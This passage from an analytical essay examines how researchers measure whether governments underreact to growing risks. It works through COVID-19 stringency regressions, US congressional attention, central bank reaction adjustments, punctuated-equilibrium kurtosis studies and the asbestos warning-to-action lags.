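If the analyst puts severity on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the fit becomes perfect, with the response equal to one unit plus one more for every doubling. Whether the government is keeping up depends on what each unit of response achieves. If each unit removes one unit of harm, the harm left over at the five dates is 0, 0, 1, 4 and 11, and the government is falling behind. If each unit halves the harm, the harm left over is 0.5 every time, and the government is holding the risk steady. To choose between these readings, the analyst has to study how the measures work, because the fit is the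 same under both.

The response scale has the same problem. Most policy scores are ordinal, so a higher number means a stronger measure, but the steps between numbers may not be equal. Scores of 1 to 5 might stand for advice, a voluntary code, a duty to report, a licence and a ban. If the real strength of these measures doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the response in the table is exactly proportional to severity after all. An analyst who trusts only the order of the scores can still compute a rank correlation, which is a perfect 1 here. But that shows only that the response rose whenever severity did, which a government could achieve with very small steps.

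### Deaths and restrictions during Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good opportunity to estimate a response slope, because nearly every government faced the same disease, counted deaths from it and changed its policy many times. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2020) describes the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, for which more than a hundred students, alumni and staff coded government measures from news articles and official announcements. School closure, for example, scores 0 for no measure, 1 for recommended closure, 2 for closing some levels and 3 for closing all of them. The tracker's stringency index rescales nine such indicators and averages them into a score from 0 to 100. Closing every school in a country and completely closing its borders therefore each add about 11 points, however much the two differ in cost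 and effect.

Hale and colleagues caution against reading the index as a measure of how appropriate or effective a response was. It leaves out enforcement. It also counts missing information as zero, so a government whose measures are hard to find looks laxer than it is.

Jalloh, Zeebari and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories*, combined the index with the cases and deaths that governments reported to the World Health Organization. They divided March 2020 to August 2021 into three six-month periods chosen in advance. For each period, they estimated how stringency varied with new cases and deaths per 100,000 people one week earlier and, in separate models, four weeks earlier.

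A straight line is a poor fit for an index that stops at 100, since it might predict a score of 110. Jalloh and colleagues therefore used fractional regression, which keeps every prediction between the floor and the ceiling. If s is the stringency score divided by 100, their model has this form:

ln[s / (1 − s)] = β × (new cases and deaths) + α × (income and health spending) + the country's own trend

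Income is measured as gross domestic product (GDP) per head. The model includes health spending as a share of GDP and the share of that spending that is public. Each country's trend can curve, which allows for a government that was gradually relaxing or tightening its rules for its own reasons. The researchers then converted the coefficients into marginal effects, the average change in the stringency score associated with one more case or death per 100,000 people in a week. This average is their version of the response slope.

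| | March–August 2020 | September 2020–February 2021 | March–August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median stringency score | 68.5 | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| Points per new death, one week later | 2.01 | 1.28 | 0.76 |
| Points per new death, four weeks later | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Points per new case, one week later | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The paper's text gives the one-week figures for deaths as 2.1, 1.3 and 0.7, which differ slightly from the table of results but show the same pattern. Both the level and the slope fell. The 95% confidence interval for the one-week death figure is 1.26 to 2.76 in the first period and 0.39 to 1.14 in the last, so the overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for the first and second periods overlap, so it is less certain how much of the fall had happened by the winter of 2020.

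Jalloh and colleagues conclude that governments responded faster and more strongly early in the pandemic. The evidence on strength is better than the evidence on speed. In the second period, the four-week figure was nearly as large as the one-week figure, as one would expect if governments had slowed down. But in the third period, the one-week figure was again much larger than the four-week figure.

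They also report that stringency was more strongly associated with deaths than with cases. This is true per unit, but there are many reported cases for each death. If one reported case in fifty ended in death, fifty new cases in the first period would be associated with a 5-point rise in stringency, more than double the rise associated with one death.

The fall in the slope has several possible explanations, and only some of them imply underreaction. One is that voters and ministers may have grown tired of restrictions, so the same number of deaths prompted less action. Another is vaccination, which would not imply underreaction because governments have less need to close schools when deaths rise if people are vaccinated. Jalloh and colleagues note that stringency fell as vaccine coverage grew, but their model does not include vaccination. Vaccines cannot explain much of the fall between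 the first two periods, since most countries had barely begun to use them by February 2021. Vaccination also did not always make restrictions unnecessary. In Seychelles, cases surged after the government suddenly relaxed its rules in April 2021, although it had quickly vaccinated 60% of the population.

Learning could also explain the lower slope. Governments closed all levels of schooling on 61% of country-days in the first period, perhaps because they knew little about the disease, and on 21% in the third. If the early closures did more harm than good, the lower slope was a correction. Governments may also have replaced closures with masks, testing and contact tracing. The Oxford tracker records all three, but they are not among the nine components of the stringency index, so a government that made the switch would seem to have weakened its response.

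The ceiling on the index is a less likely cause of the lower slope. In a model of this form, a given change in a predictor moves the score most when the score is near 50, and the median was closer to 50 in the last period than in the first. Researchers could separate fatigue from vaccination by comparing countries, since fatigue should have lowered the slope everywhere, while vaccination should have lowered it mainly where vaccines had reached most people.

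The regional estimates vary far more than the global ones. In the first period, one more death per 100,000 people was associated, within a week, with a rise of about 2 points in Europe, 25 in Africa and 97 in the Western Pacific, almost no change in the Americas, and a fall of nearly 9 points in the Eastern Mediterranean. The Western Pacific figure, which spans almost the whole scale, is probably so high because governments there imposed strict rules after very few deaths, and the model scales up that response to a death rate that many of them had not reached.

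The four-week regional figures for the same period may be mislabeled. Those printed for Africa are identical to the global figures, down to the confidence intervals, which suggests that the table's columns were misaligned during publication. The negative association with deaths that the article reports for Europe may therefore belong to another region.

Countries that spent more of their GDP on health had less stringent policies. In the first period, stringency was 1.33 points lower for each additional percentage point of GDP spent on health. Jalloh and colleagues suggest that such countries may have relied on their hospitals instead, but they did not test this. The finding concerns the level of the response, so it does not show whether these countries reacted less to each death. Jalloh and colleagues also lacked comparable data on hospital beds, and they say they cannot draw causal conclusions.

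Hale and colleagues offer a simpler comparison, the Response-Risk Ratio. They plot the highest response each country had reached against its total number of cases, and draw a line for the average country. A country below the line has done less than average for its number of cases. Its distance from the line is a residual, so it has the weakness described above. The number of cases also depends partly on policy. The more a government tests, the more cases it finds and the greater its risk appears, so a country that hardly tests may look safe. Hale and colleagues point out that testing also raises a country's response score. They consider deaths less dependent on testing, although countries define a Covid-19 death differently.

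Many other studies of pandemic policy run the regression in the opposite direction. Shafi and Mallinson (2023), in *Disproportionate policy dynamics in crisis and uncertainty*, used data for 2020 to test whether policy explained cases and deaths. They found that more income support and debt relief were associated with a lower rate of deaths for up to four weeks, and that broad policy interventions were associated with a short-term reduction. These results bear on whether the measures worked, but a government could adopt effective measures too late. The results therefore do not show whether governments did more when the danger was greater, even though the article's abstract describes national policies as ranging from overreaction to underreaction.

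### Unemployment, crime and poverty in Congress

A pandemic lasts a few years, but the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner (2005) studied a longer record in *The Politics of Attention*. They compared the severity of problems with the attention the US government gave them after the Second World War. They chose the economy, crime and poverty because each has a widely known indicator of severity, so a lack of data could not explain a weak response. For each problem, they tried to explain how many hearings Congress held and what laws or budgets followed. Their equation for hearings included the severity indicator, the share of people who named the issue as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls, and the political leanings of the public and of Congress.

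For the economy, this equation explained about 80% of the variation in hearings. Only public concern and the ideology of Congress had statistically significant effects. Unemployment did not, although its correlation with public concern was 0.71. Jones and Baumgartner infer that economic conditions affected Congress only through public concern.

Despite that result, Congress may still have responded to unemployment. If unemployment alarms voters, who then alarm Congress, an equation that holds voters' alarm constant will hide the response. A researcher who wants the response slope should first leave public concern out of the equation, then add it to see whether the effect operates through that concern. Likewise, if severity affects policy only by producing warnings, it will appear to have no effect in an equation that also includes the warnings.

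Hearings on crime, by contrast, rose with the violent crime rate reported by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and were largely unrelated to public concern, which was lowest in the 1980s, when hearings peaked. This finding also depends on the choice of indicator. The FBI's figures count crimes reported to the police and kept rising after the early 1970s, when surveys of victims already put violent crime close to its peak. Judged by the surveys, Congress was holding more and more hearings on a problem that had stopped growing.

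Federal spending on crime and justice also rose with the reported crime rate, but when crime fell in the 1990s, spending kept growing. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to the agencies and interest groups that earlier spending had created, since these could argue that the programmes were working and should continue. A single slope cannot describe a budget that rises as a problem worsens but does not fall as it eases, so researchers should estimate separate slopes for increases and decreases in severity.

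The relationship between severity and government response was negative for poverty. The federal government became interested in poverty in the early 1960s, while the poverty rate was falling sharply, and the largest jump in spending came in 1975. When poverty rose between 1978 and 1982, neither hearings nor budgets rose with it. The early fall in poverty came before the large increases in spending, so spending cannot explain it, although a negative slope can mean that spending reduced the problem.

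In all three cases, laws were harder to explain than hearings. Holding a hearing takes much less agreement than passing a law, and Jones and Baumgartner build a broader theory of abrupt policy change on such differences. A government can therefore be responsive on one measure and slow on another, so a study that counts hearings will usually find less underreaction than one that counts laws.

Jones and Baumgartner also warn against studying one issue at a time. Attention to the economy did not track unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Cold War, the Vietnam War and unrest in American cities were competing for attention. A legislature that neglects a growing problem to deal with a worse one may have its priorities right. To account for this, the equation needs a term for the severity of competing problems, but many of these problems, such as poor corporate governance, have no reliable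 indicator.

### Shared trends and feedback

Two things that grow over time will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Over the past thirty years, a count of AI regulations would correlate well with the world's population. The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. In the worked example, severity rises by 1, 2, 4 and 8, while the response rises by 1 every time. The correlation of 0.93 between the levels disappears when changes are compared, because the response grew by the same amount however much severity rose. A government that added one measure a year out of habit would have produced the same figures.

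Jalloh and colleagues control for trends by fitting a separate curve to each country, so their estimates depend on weeks when deaths and stringency departed from that curve. This removes coincidental trends, but also any genuine response that grew steadily with the danger. For a risk that has only ever grown, there may be little left to analyse. Five or ten annual observations of two rising lines show little more than that both rose. Comparing several governments helps, provided they did not all face the same trend or copy one another.

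Feedback is harder to handle, because a successful policy lowers the severity it responds to. A good thermostat keeps a house at 20°C all winter by making the heating burn more fuel on cold days. Someone who plotted fuel against room temperature would find no relationship and might conclude that the heating does not respond to the cold. Similarly, a government that acts early and effectively may have strict rules and few deaths. A government that acts late has many deaths before it has strict rules, and the regression may give it the steeper slope.

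Lagging deaths by a week helps a little, since this week's rules cannot have changed last week's deaths. But last month's rules could have, and they are often still in force. Studies of whether policy works have the reverse problem, because governments tighten restrictions when deaths are rising. Strict rules may then seem to go with more deaths even if they save lives.

In the house example, the solution is to plot fuel use against the outdoor temperature, which the heating cannot affect. Policy researchers likewise look for a source of danger that the government did not cause.

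### The optimal reaction adjustment

Economists have developed this idea furthest for central banks, which raise interest rates to lower inflation and cut them to reduce unemployment. In *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, Barnichon and Mesters (2023) argue that inflation and unemployment figures alone don't reliably show how well a bank performed. A bank may have inherited a weak economy, had worse luck than its predecessors, or faced an economy that was harder to control. They therefore study how each bank reacted to shocks, which are disturbances its policy did not cause, such as a jump in oil prices.

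The method needs two estimates. The first, Γ, is what a shock did to inflation and unemployment under the policy in force, including whatever the bank did to soften the blow. The second, R, is what happens to inflation and unemployment when the bank changes its interest rate for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. R allows the researcher to work out what a stronger reaction would have achieved. The optimal reaction adjustment, τ*, is the change in the bank's reaction that would have done most to reduce the damage:

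τ* = −(R′R)⁻¹R′Γ

When a central bank has a single objective, its missing reaction can be calculated with one division, as the economist David Romer (2024) shows in *Discussion of "Evaluating Policy Institutions"*. If a shock raises inflation by *a* points under the actual policy, and a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by *b* points, the bank should have raised its rate by a further *a*/*b* points. For example, if the shock adds 2 points to inflation and a one-point rate rise removes 0.5, the bank should have raised its rate by 4 more points.

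With two objectives, the bank faces a trade-off. Suppose the shock leaves inflation 2 points higher and unemployment 1 point higher, while a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by 1 point and raises unemployment by 0.5. R′Γ is the sum of the products of the two effects on each objective, (−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = −1.5. R′R is the sum of the squared effects of the rate rise, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Dividing R′Γ by R′R and changing the sign gives 1.2, so the bank should have raised its rate by another 1.2 points. Inflation would then have been 0.8 points higher and unemployment 1.6 points higher, and the sum of their squares, the measure of damage, would have fallen from 5 to 3.2. Raising the rate by another 2 points instead would have cancelled the inflation but left damage of 4.

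If the shock had instead raised inflation by 1 point and unemployment by 2, the adjustment would be zero. The damage would again be 5, but no other interest rate would have reduced it. A critic who looked only at outcomes would treat the two banks alike, although only one of them underreacted.

The researcher does not need a complete model of the economy or a record of the bank's decision rule, because the effects of that rule already show up in Γ. The method still needs a definition of damage as its benchmark. Barnichon and Mesters add up the squares of inflation and unemployment over 20 quarters, giving the two equal weight.

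They applied the method to the United States from 1879 to 2019, in four periods, using five kinds of shock: bank panics, military spending, energy prices, inflation expectations, and productivity. For each period they also needed changes in interest rates that the economy had not caused. For the years before the Federal Reserve existed, they used gold discoveries, which increased the money supply at more or less random times. For recent decades they used surprises in financial markets around the Federal Reserve's announcements.

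Between 1913 and 1941, the Federal Reserve tended to raise its rate after a bank panic, when it should have cut it. Barnichon and Mesters estimate that better reactions would have lowered unemployment by about 10 percentage points in the early 1930s. Between 1954 and 1984, the Fed reacted too weakly to most shocks, above all to rising expectations of inflation. By their estimate, better reactions would have meant interest rates up to 6 points higher in the 1970s, which could have prevented about 5 points of inflation but raised unemployment slightly. After 1990, the underreaction was small and, in the main results, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

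Romer doubts that all of these shocks came from outside policy. The bank panics of the 1930s resulted partly from an economic collapse that poor policy had helped cause, and the Federal Reserve made them worse by failing to lend to struggling banks. Inflation expectations are also likely to be less stable when a central bank has let inflation swing widely. An analyst who treats such events as bad luck will underestimate the harm done by poor policy. Similarly, a researcher who judged only a government's reaction to an accident would rate the government too favorably if it had let the hazard build up for years.

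Romer also objects that the method ignores policy's effect on average inflation and unemployment. He calculates that about a quarter of the loss between 1954 and 1984 came from average inflation above 2%. In the response equation, the adjustment corrects the slope but not the level. He values the work more for its method than for its conclusions so far. A later version, *Evaluating Policy Institutions* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2024), expresses its results as a "Distance to Minimum Loss", the part of the damage for which an institution can be held accountable.

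This approach requires many shocks and some accidental variation in policy. Barnichon and Mesters had about thirty years of quarterly data for each period. A researcher studying a new technology may have five years of data, one or two serious incidents and one law.

### Misjudging a danger and failing to act on it

A response slope can be too low because officials underestimate how much the danger has grown, or because they estimate it correctly but do little. Maor used documents and testimony to build a typology with these two categories. Where officials publish forecasts, statistics can help researchers distinguish between the two causes.

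Kučinskas and Peters (2018), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, apply the term underreaction only to beliefs, so a forecaster underreacts to a shock by perceiving its effect as smaller than it is. A minister who foresaw a disaster perfectly and did nothing would not have underreacted by this definition, though Maor would probably say that she had.

Their test uses forecast errors, the differences between what happened and what the forecaster predicted. Imagine that an unexpected oil shock adds 4 points to inflation in one quarter, 2 in the next and 1 in the one after. Every forecaster misses the first 4 points. One who understands the shock makes no further errors. One who expects only half of its lingering effect is too low by 1 point and then by 0.5, while one who expects double the effect is too high by 2 points and then by 1. Errors that continue in the same direction after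 a shock therefore suggest underreaction, and errors that change direction suggest overreaction.

If there is a single kind of shock, this test requires only forecasts, outcomes and a rough idea of whether the shock raises or lowers the variable. With several kinds, the researcher must also isolate the shock of interest. Kučinskas and Peters show that some common shortcuts can give the wrong answer. For example, errors can persist in one direction even when a forecaster overreacts, if the overreaction extends to both recent and older news. They applied their method to a survey of professional forecasters in the United States and found that the forecasters underreacted to shocks that affected everyone, such as surprise changes in interest rates, and briefly overreacted to information of their own.

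A researcher could use the same idea to split the response slope into two parts:

response slope = (change in official forecast ÷ change in severity) × (change in response ÷ change in official forecast)

If severity rises by 10, the official forecast by 4 and the response by 2, the slope is 0.2, which is 0.4 for belief multiplied by 0.5 for action. Another government might raise its forecast by the full 10 and its response by 2. Its slope is also 0.2, with 1 for belief and 0.2 for action. Accurate information would raise the first government's response from 2 to 5 if that government kept acting on its forecasts as before. It would not change the second government's response, because that government's forecast already matches the rise in severity.

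This calculation relies on the official forecast matching what officials believe, which is often doubtful. Kučinskas and Peters note that apparent underreaction can come from strategic behaviour or slow information as well as psychological bias. A government that wants to avoid costly measures has a reason to publish a reassuring forecast, which will make its failure to act look like an honest mistake. Many governments have never made a numerical forecast of the harm from a new technology. In those cases, a researcher may be able to estimate the overall slope but cannot divide it this way.

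## Can underreaction be seen in the pattern of policy change alone?

Estimating a response slope requires a measure of severity, and many risks have none. Some political scientists avoid the problem by studying only what governments did, using thousands of yearly changes in laws, hearings and budgets. They argue that a government that kept pace with its problems would make mostly small and moderate changes, while one that neglected problems until they became acute would change almost nothing for years and then make a few very large changes. If they are right, a researcher could find signs of underreaction without measuring how severe any risk was.

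### How neglected problems lead to sudden change

The argument comes from punctuated equilibrium theory, which Baumgartner and Jones introduced to the study of policy in 1993. The policy scholars Howlett and Cashore trace the idea to palaeobiology, where Eldredge and Gould proposed in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in bursts. An older theory, incrementalism, holds that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner accept that this explains why policy changes slowly, but say it does little to explain how officials decide on an adjustment.

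Punctuated equilibrium theory starts from the premise that a government faces thousands of problems, but its leaders can give serious attention to only a few at once. They watch a limited set of indicators, so a problem outside that set can grow without prompting any action. Even when they notice a problem, they may do nothing until it seems urgent enough to displace something else. Each year of inaction widens the gap between the problem and the policy, a process scholars call error accumulation. Eventually a crisis, a campaign or a new government puts the issue on the agenda, and politicians try to make up for lost time with one large policy change.

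Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, attribute much of the delay to institutional friction, the difficulty that rules and procedures add to turning information into policy. Without friction, they write, the change in policy would be R = βS, where S is the incoming information and β is the benefit of acting on it. With friction, it is R = βS − C, where C is the amount of friction, and the government does nothing until βS exceeds C. C is high for an American law, which needs the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president. Many modest proposals therefore fail, and supporters who have built a majority large enough to win tend to use it for a big change.

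Their main example is Social Security, the American public pension. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged its expansion throughout the 1940s, advisory commissions recommended reform, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. But between 1939 and 1950, Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered far more people. Real spending grew by 25% in the next fiscal year and by 37% the year after.

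Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare sudden policy changes to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and when they slip, the violence comes from that accumulated pressure rather than from a sudden new force. On this view, governments underrespond for a long time and then overrespond. The pressure needed to move them also varies, because a problem can reach the agenda more easily if it is related to one that already preoccupies ministers.

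### Measuring a punctuated pattern

Suppose two agencies each add 30 million to their annual budgets over ten years. The table gives the change in each year, in millions.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agency | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Punctuated agency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 26 |

Researchers usually summarise this difference with kurtosis:

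K = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean)²]²

The mean change is 3 in both cases. For the punctuated agency, the last year is 23 above the mean and the others are 2 or 3 below it. The average squared deviation is 59 and the average fourth power of the deviations is 28,031, so K is 28,031 ÷ 59², or about 8.1. Nearly all of the fourth-power average comes from the final year, because 23⁴ is almost 280,000. For the steady agency, K is 2.2.

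A normal curve, the bell shape that results when many small independent influences add up, has a K of 3. Distributions with a higher K are called leptokurtic, and in policy data they typically have a tall peak of tiny changes, few moderate changes and long tails of extreme ones. Because one outlier can dominate K, many researchers prefer L-kurtosis, which uses the ranked values instead of fourth powers. L-kurtosis is 0.123 for a normal curve, 0.14 for the steady agency and 0.86 for the punctuated one.

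### Friction in the United States, Denmark and Belgium

If friction causes punctuation, institutions with more friction should have higher kurtosis. Jones and colleagues tested this on 15 American datasets with 305,486 observations in total. They sorted hearings, laws, executive orders and news stories into about 20 policy topics and measured the yearly percentage change in each topic's share of the total. For example, if health care rose from 10% to 12% of all hearings, that counted as a 20% increase. They also examined budgets, election results and a century of daily stock prices.

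Every distribution had a kurtosis above 3. The average was 6.4 for elections, stock prices and newspaper coverage, which Jones and colleagues treated as inputs to government. It was about 23 for policy processes such as hearings and laws, and 72 for budgets. The theory predicts that laws are more punctuated than hearings, because passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing, but House hearings had a kurtosis of 29.3 and laws 23.8. When Jones and colleagues fitted curves to the distributions instead, laws were more punctuated than hearings. But presidential elections, which had a higher kurtosis than House elections, were less punctuated than House elections by the fitted curves.

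The United States is a convenient case for a theory of friction because its constitution was designed to obstruct hasty action. Parliamentary systems are supposed to turn a majority's wishes into policy more easily, so Baumgartner and colleagues added Denmark and Belgium, for a total of 32 data series. All 32 had a kurtosis well above that of a normal curve. The averages below come from their figures for the individual series.

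| | United States: K (L-kurtosis) | Denmark: K (L-kurtosis) | Belgium: K (L-kurtosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as elections and news | 12.1 (0.26) | 12.0 (0.25) | 15.6 (0.24) |
| Policy processes, such as bills and laws | 28.7 (0.26) | 23.6 (0.29) | 15.8 (0.30) |
| Budgets | 61.3 (0.51) | 142.6 (0.46) | 57.8 (0.64) |

(The published L-kurtosis for Danish radio news is 0.025, but its K is 18.3, so the average assumes that the authors meant 0.25.)

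Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that friction increases at each stage of the policy cycle, and that this matters more than the differences between countries. Budgets are far more punctuated than anything else in all three countries. The evidence that punctuation increases between inputs and processes is weaker. The increase disappears in the United States when measured with L-kurtosis, which they consider more accurate, and almost disappears in Belgium when measured with kurtosis (K). The Belgian series also cover only about ten annual changes each.

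### When a crisis absorbs attention

Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, object that kurtosis describes only the tails of a distribution, although many scholars also use it as evidence of how small ordinary changes are. American lawmaking illustrates the risk of using it this way. *Measuring the stasis* (2024) reports that between 1948 and 2020 kurtosis fell for law passage and rose for budget changes. According to *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, small changes became rarer after 1995, while moderate and very large ones became more common, so the fall in kurtosis does not mean that lawmaking became smoother.

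Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues therefore measured the variance of policy changes separately from the length of the tails. They tested whether economic crises draw attention away from other subjects, using data from 13 Western European countries over about three decades from 1980. They defined a crisis as any full year in which a country's real GDP shrank, and counted 45. To measure policy, they drew up a grid of possible targets and instruments and recorded the share each country had filled. If the only targets were carbon monoxide from cars and from factories, and the only instruments were a tax and an emission limit, a government that taxed both sources and set no emission limits would fill half the grid. France's social policy filled about 12% of its grid in 1980 and 16.5% in 2005.

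During crises, the variance of changes fell by 58% in social policy, 67% in environmental policy and 83% in "morality" policy, which covered abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and pornography. Morality policy is the furthest of the three from the economy, so its larger fall is what one would expect if the crisis was absorbing politicians' attention. But when social policy did change a lot, the changes were more extreme than in normal years. Environmental policy showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, and morality policy showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that in a recession a reform reaches the agenda only if someone can present it as part of the recovery, as the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder did with his overhaul of unemployment benefits. They also considered whether a shortage of money was the real cause, and found that allowing for strict fiscal rules did not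 alter their main results.

These findings support the theory's premise that governments give other business less attention while they deal with a crisis, but they do not show that the neglected areas needed more policy. A recession can reduce pollution by closing factories, so a government that passes fewer environmental rules during one may be responding sensibly. The grid also records whether a rule exists but not how strict it is, so halving an emissions limit would not count as a change.

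### Do systems with more error suffer more disasters?

If neglected problems build up until they cause a crisis, the damage should be visible in outcomes as well as in policy. In *Political institutions, punctuated equilibrium theory, and policy disasters*, Fagan (2023) argues that political systems that accumulate more error will suffer more policy disasters, meaning extremely bad outcomes that were unintended and avoidable. He expects more disasters where information flows poorly to policymakers and where there are many veto players (people or bodies that must agree to a change), and he expects information to matter more.

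In a 2021 preprint of the article, Fagan divides policy disasters into those caused by negligence and those caused by mistakes. Negligence is close to underreaction, but mistakes could just as easily result from doing too much. He tests the theory on financial crises and on natural and technological disasters in seventy countries over sixty years, and reports strong evidence that countries with weaker information flows and more veto players tended to be at greater risk of disaster.

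Poor information and veto players roughly match the two dimensions of Maor's typology. Fagan's approach also has an advantage over kurtosis, because a count of disasters is independent of the policy record. But the number of disasters a country suffers depends on its wealth, geography and exposure to foreign banks as well as its institutions. A government that controls information may also conceal disasters, so the true effect of poor information could be larger than the recorded effect. And a higher average risk does not show whether negligence caused any particular disaster.

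### The same pattern from different causes

The invented budgets show that we can learn little from the shape of policy change without a measure of the problem. Suppose the cost of the punctuated agency's work grew by 3 million every year. After nine years its budget would be 23 million too small, and the last increase would close the gap, as the theory describes. Now suppose the cost grew by exactly the amounts in the table, with almost no growth for nine years and then an epidemic that required another 26 million. The agency would have responded perfectly every year, yet the kurtosis of its budget changes would still be 8.1, the same as in the first case.

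The steady agency could also be the one that underreacts. If its work grew ten times as fast as its budget, it would fall further behind each year, but its budget changes would still have a kurtosis of 2.2, because scaling every change by the same factor leaves kurtosis unchanged. Likewise, in the equation R = βS, if the incoming information S follows a normal curve, so does the response R, whether β is 0.9 or 0.01. Kurtosis can therefore detect a government that responds in bursts but, like a regression residual, it can't detect one that always does too little.

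Punctuation does not reliably distinguish underreaction from overreaction either. The first version of the punctuated agency ends an underreaction, by Maor's standard, when it receives an increase of 26 million, because the increase only brings its budget to the level its work requires. It still looks like an overresponse, since the work grew by only 3 million that year. An increase of 40 million would have been excessive, and it would also have produced a long tail. Excess can also develop later, as when American spending on crime kept growing after crime had fallen. Baumgartner and colleagues found that cuts were generally less punctuated than increases, perhaps because governments are slower to leave a policy area than to enter one. A government could therefore do too little for one decade and too much for the next. A researcher could see this only by comparing the changes, in order, with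 severity at each date, and a frequency distribution discards the order. It also cannot separate a lasting increase from a temporary one. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes a punctuation as a jump from one stable level of output to another, but a one-year spike followed by a cut also adds extreme values to the tails.

Baumgartner and colleagues, who defend the theory, have a statistical answer to the suggestion that severity itself jumps. They argue that thousands of largely independent problems are getting better or worse across a whole government, so by the central limit theorem their combined changes should follow a normal curve. If policy changes do not, they conclude, politics must have caused the distortion. But the theorem applies to sums and averages, and most of these studies pool the changes in each topic without averaging them. A pool can have long tails even if the changes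 within every topic follow a normal curve. Suppose nine-tenths of programmes have yearly changes with a standard deviation of 1% and the rest have one of 10%, all following normal curves. The pooled kurtosis is about 25, slightly more than the average that Jones and colleagues found for policy processes, although no single programme has a punctuated history.

Jones and colleagues recognise that pooling may have mixed different processes, but they found no difference when they repeated their analysis with broader budget categories. They also point to total federal spending from 1800 to 1994, a single series that needs no pooling and has a kurtosis of about 60. That period includes the Civil War and two world wars, when the need for spending did jump. However, Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on French budgets since 1820 that found the pattern nearly as strong with wars and foreign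 occupation excluded. A 2014 conference paper, *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public*, found that removing potentially misleading series from the US budget data made little difference to the overall shape. These checks make it unlikely that wars or faulty data alone explain the long tails. They do not rule out variation among programmes, and Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010), in *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending*, found large differences between categories of spending even though the overall patterns in Denmark and the United States were similar.

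The defenders' better argument compares institutions instead of relying on a normal curve. All the institutions in a country face the same problems, so if budgets are more punctuated than elections or news coverage, the additional punctuation cannot come from the problems. This is persuasive evidence that something in the political process distorts the response. Friction could be the cause, but so could imitation. Politicians and journalists copy one another, so a small event can attract a surge of attention that has little to do with the danger. Jones and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the two causes, and Walgrave and Vliegenthart found in *Why are policy agendas punctuated* that both contributed to the pattern in Belgium. The cause matters for a charge of underreaction, because a jump that follows years of friction may be overdue, while one caused by imitation may be unnecessary.

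None of these replies applies to a government's handling of a single risk. Baumgartner and colleagues say that the central limit theorem does not apply to a single policy area, where a war or a drought can dominate the record, and they present their method as one for whole governments over long periods. A new technology also provides too few observations. The maximum kurtosis of a series of *n* changes is (*n*² − 3*n* + 3) ÷ (*n* − 1), which is 8.1 for ten annual changes. For five it is 3.25, barely above the normal curve's 3, even if the government did nothing for four years and banned the technology in the fifth.

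## How long did governments take to act on warnings about earlier technologies?

The history of a single technology contains too few policy changes for a frequency distribution, but a historian can still calculate the response lag by counting the years between the first credible warning of a hazard and the first effective measure against it. This method doesn't need a severity series or a regression.

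The best-known collection of such lags is a pair of volumes that the European Environment Agency (EEA) published in 2001 and 2013. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings*, editors Harremoës, Gee and colleagues asked each case study's author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it and when, what the costs and benefits of their choices were, and what others could learn. The editors' closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, puts the gap between warning and effective action at years or decades in many cases and at over a century in some.

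The case authors found the question about costs the hardest, and few answered it fully. The lags therefore measure time, not underreaction in Maor's sense, which requires a benchmark. A ten-year lag might include nine years of negligence or nine years in which nobody could yet have justified a ban. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the same volume accepts that nobody could have foreseen some of the harms.

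### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles were sharp and jagged under a microscope, as Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who had worked in the industry for 14 years. The patient said he was the only survivor of the ten people in the workroom when he joined. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the patient's claim, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

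By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government waited for a study of 363 workers, which found in 1930 that a quarter of them had the lung disease asbestosis, as did 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, but these covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect people who worked with the finished material, such as insulation workers. The authorities prosecuted only two offenders before 1969.

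In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Just months of exposure seemed enough to cause it. Britain tightened its asbestos rules in 1969 without taking cancer into account, and a full ban took effect in 1999.

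The lag, in years, depends on which of these events the historian chooses:

| Warning | To the 1931 dust rules | To the 1969 rules | To the 1999 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 71 | 101 |
| Government study, 1930 | 1 | 39 | 69 |
| Mesothelioma study, 1960 | – | 9 | 39 |

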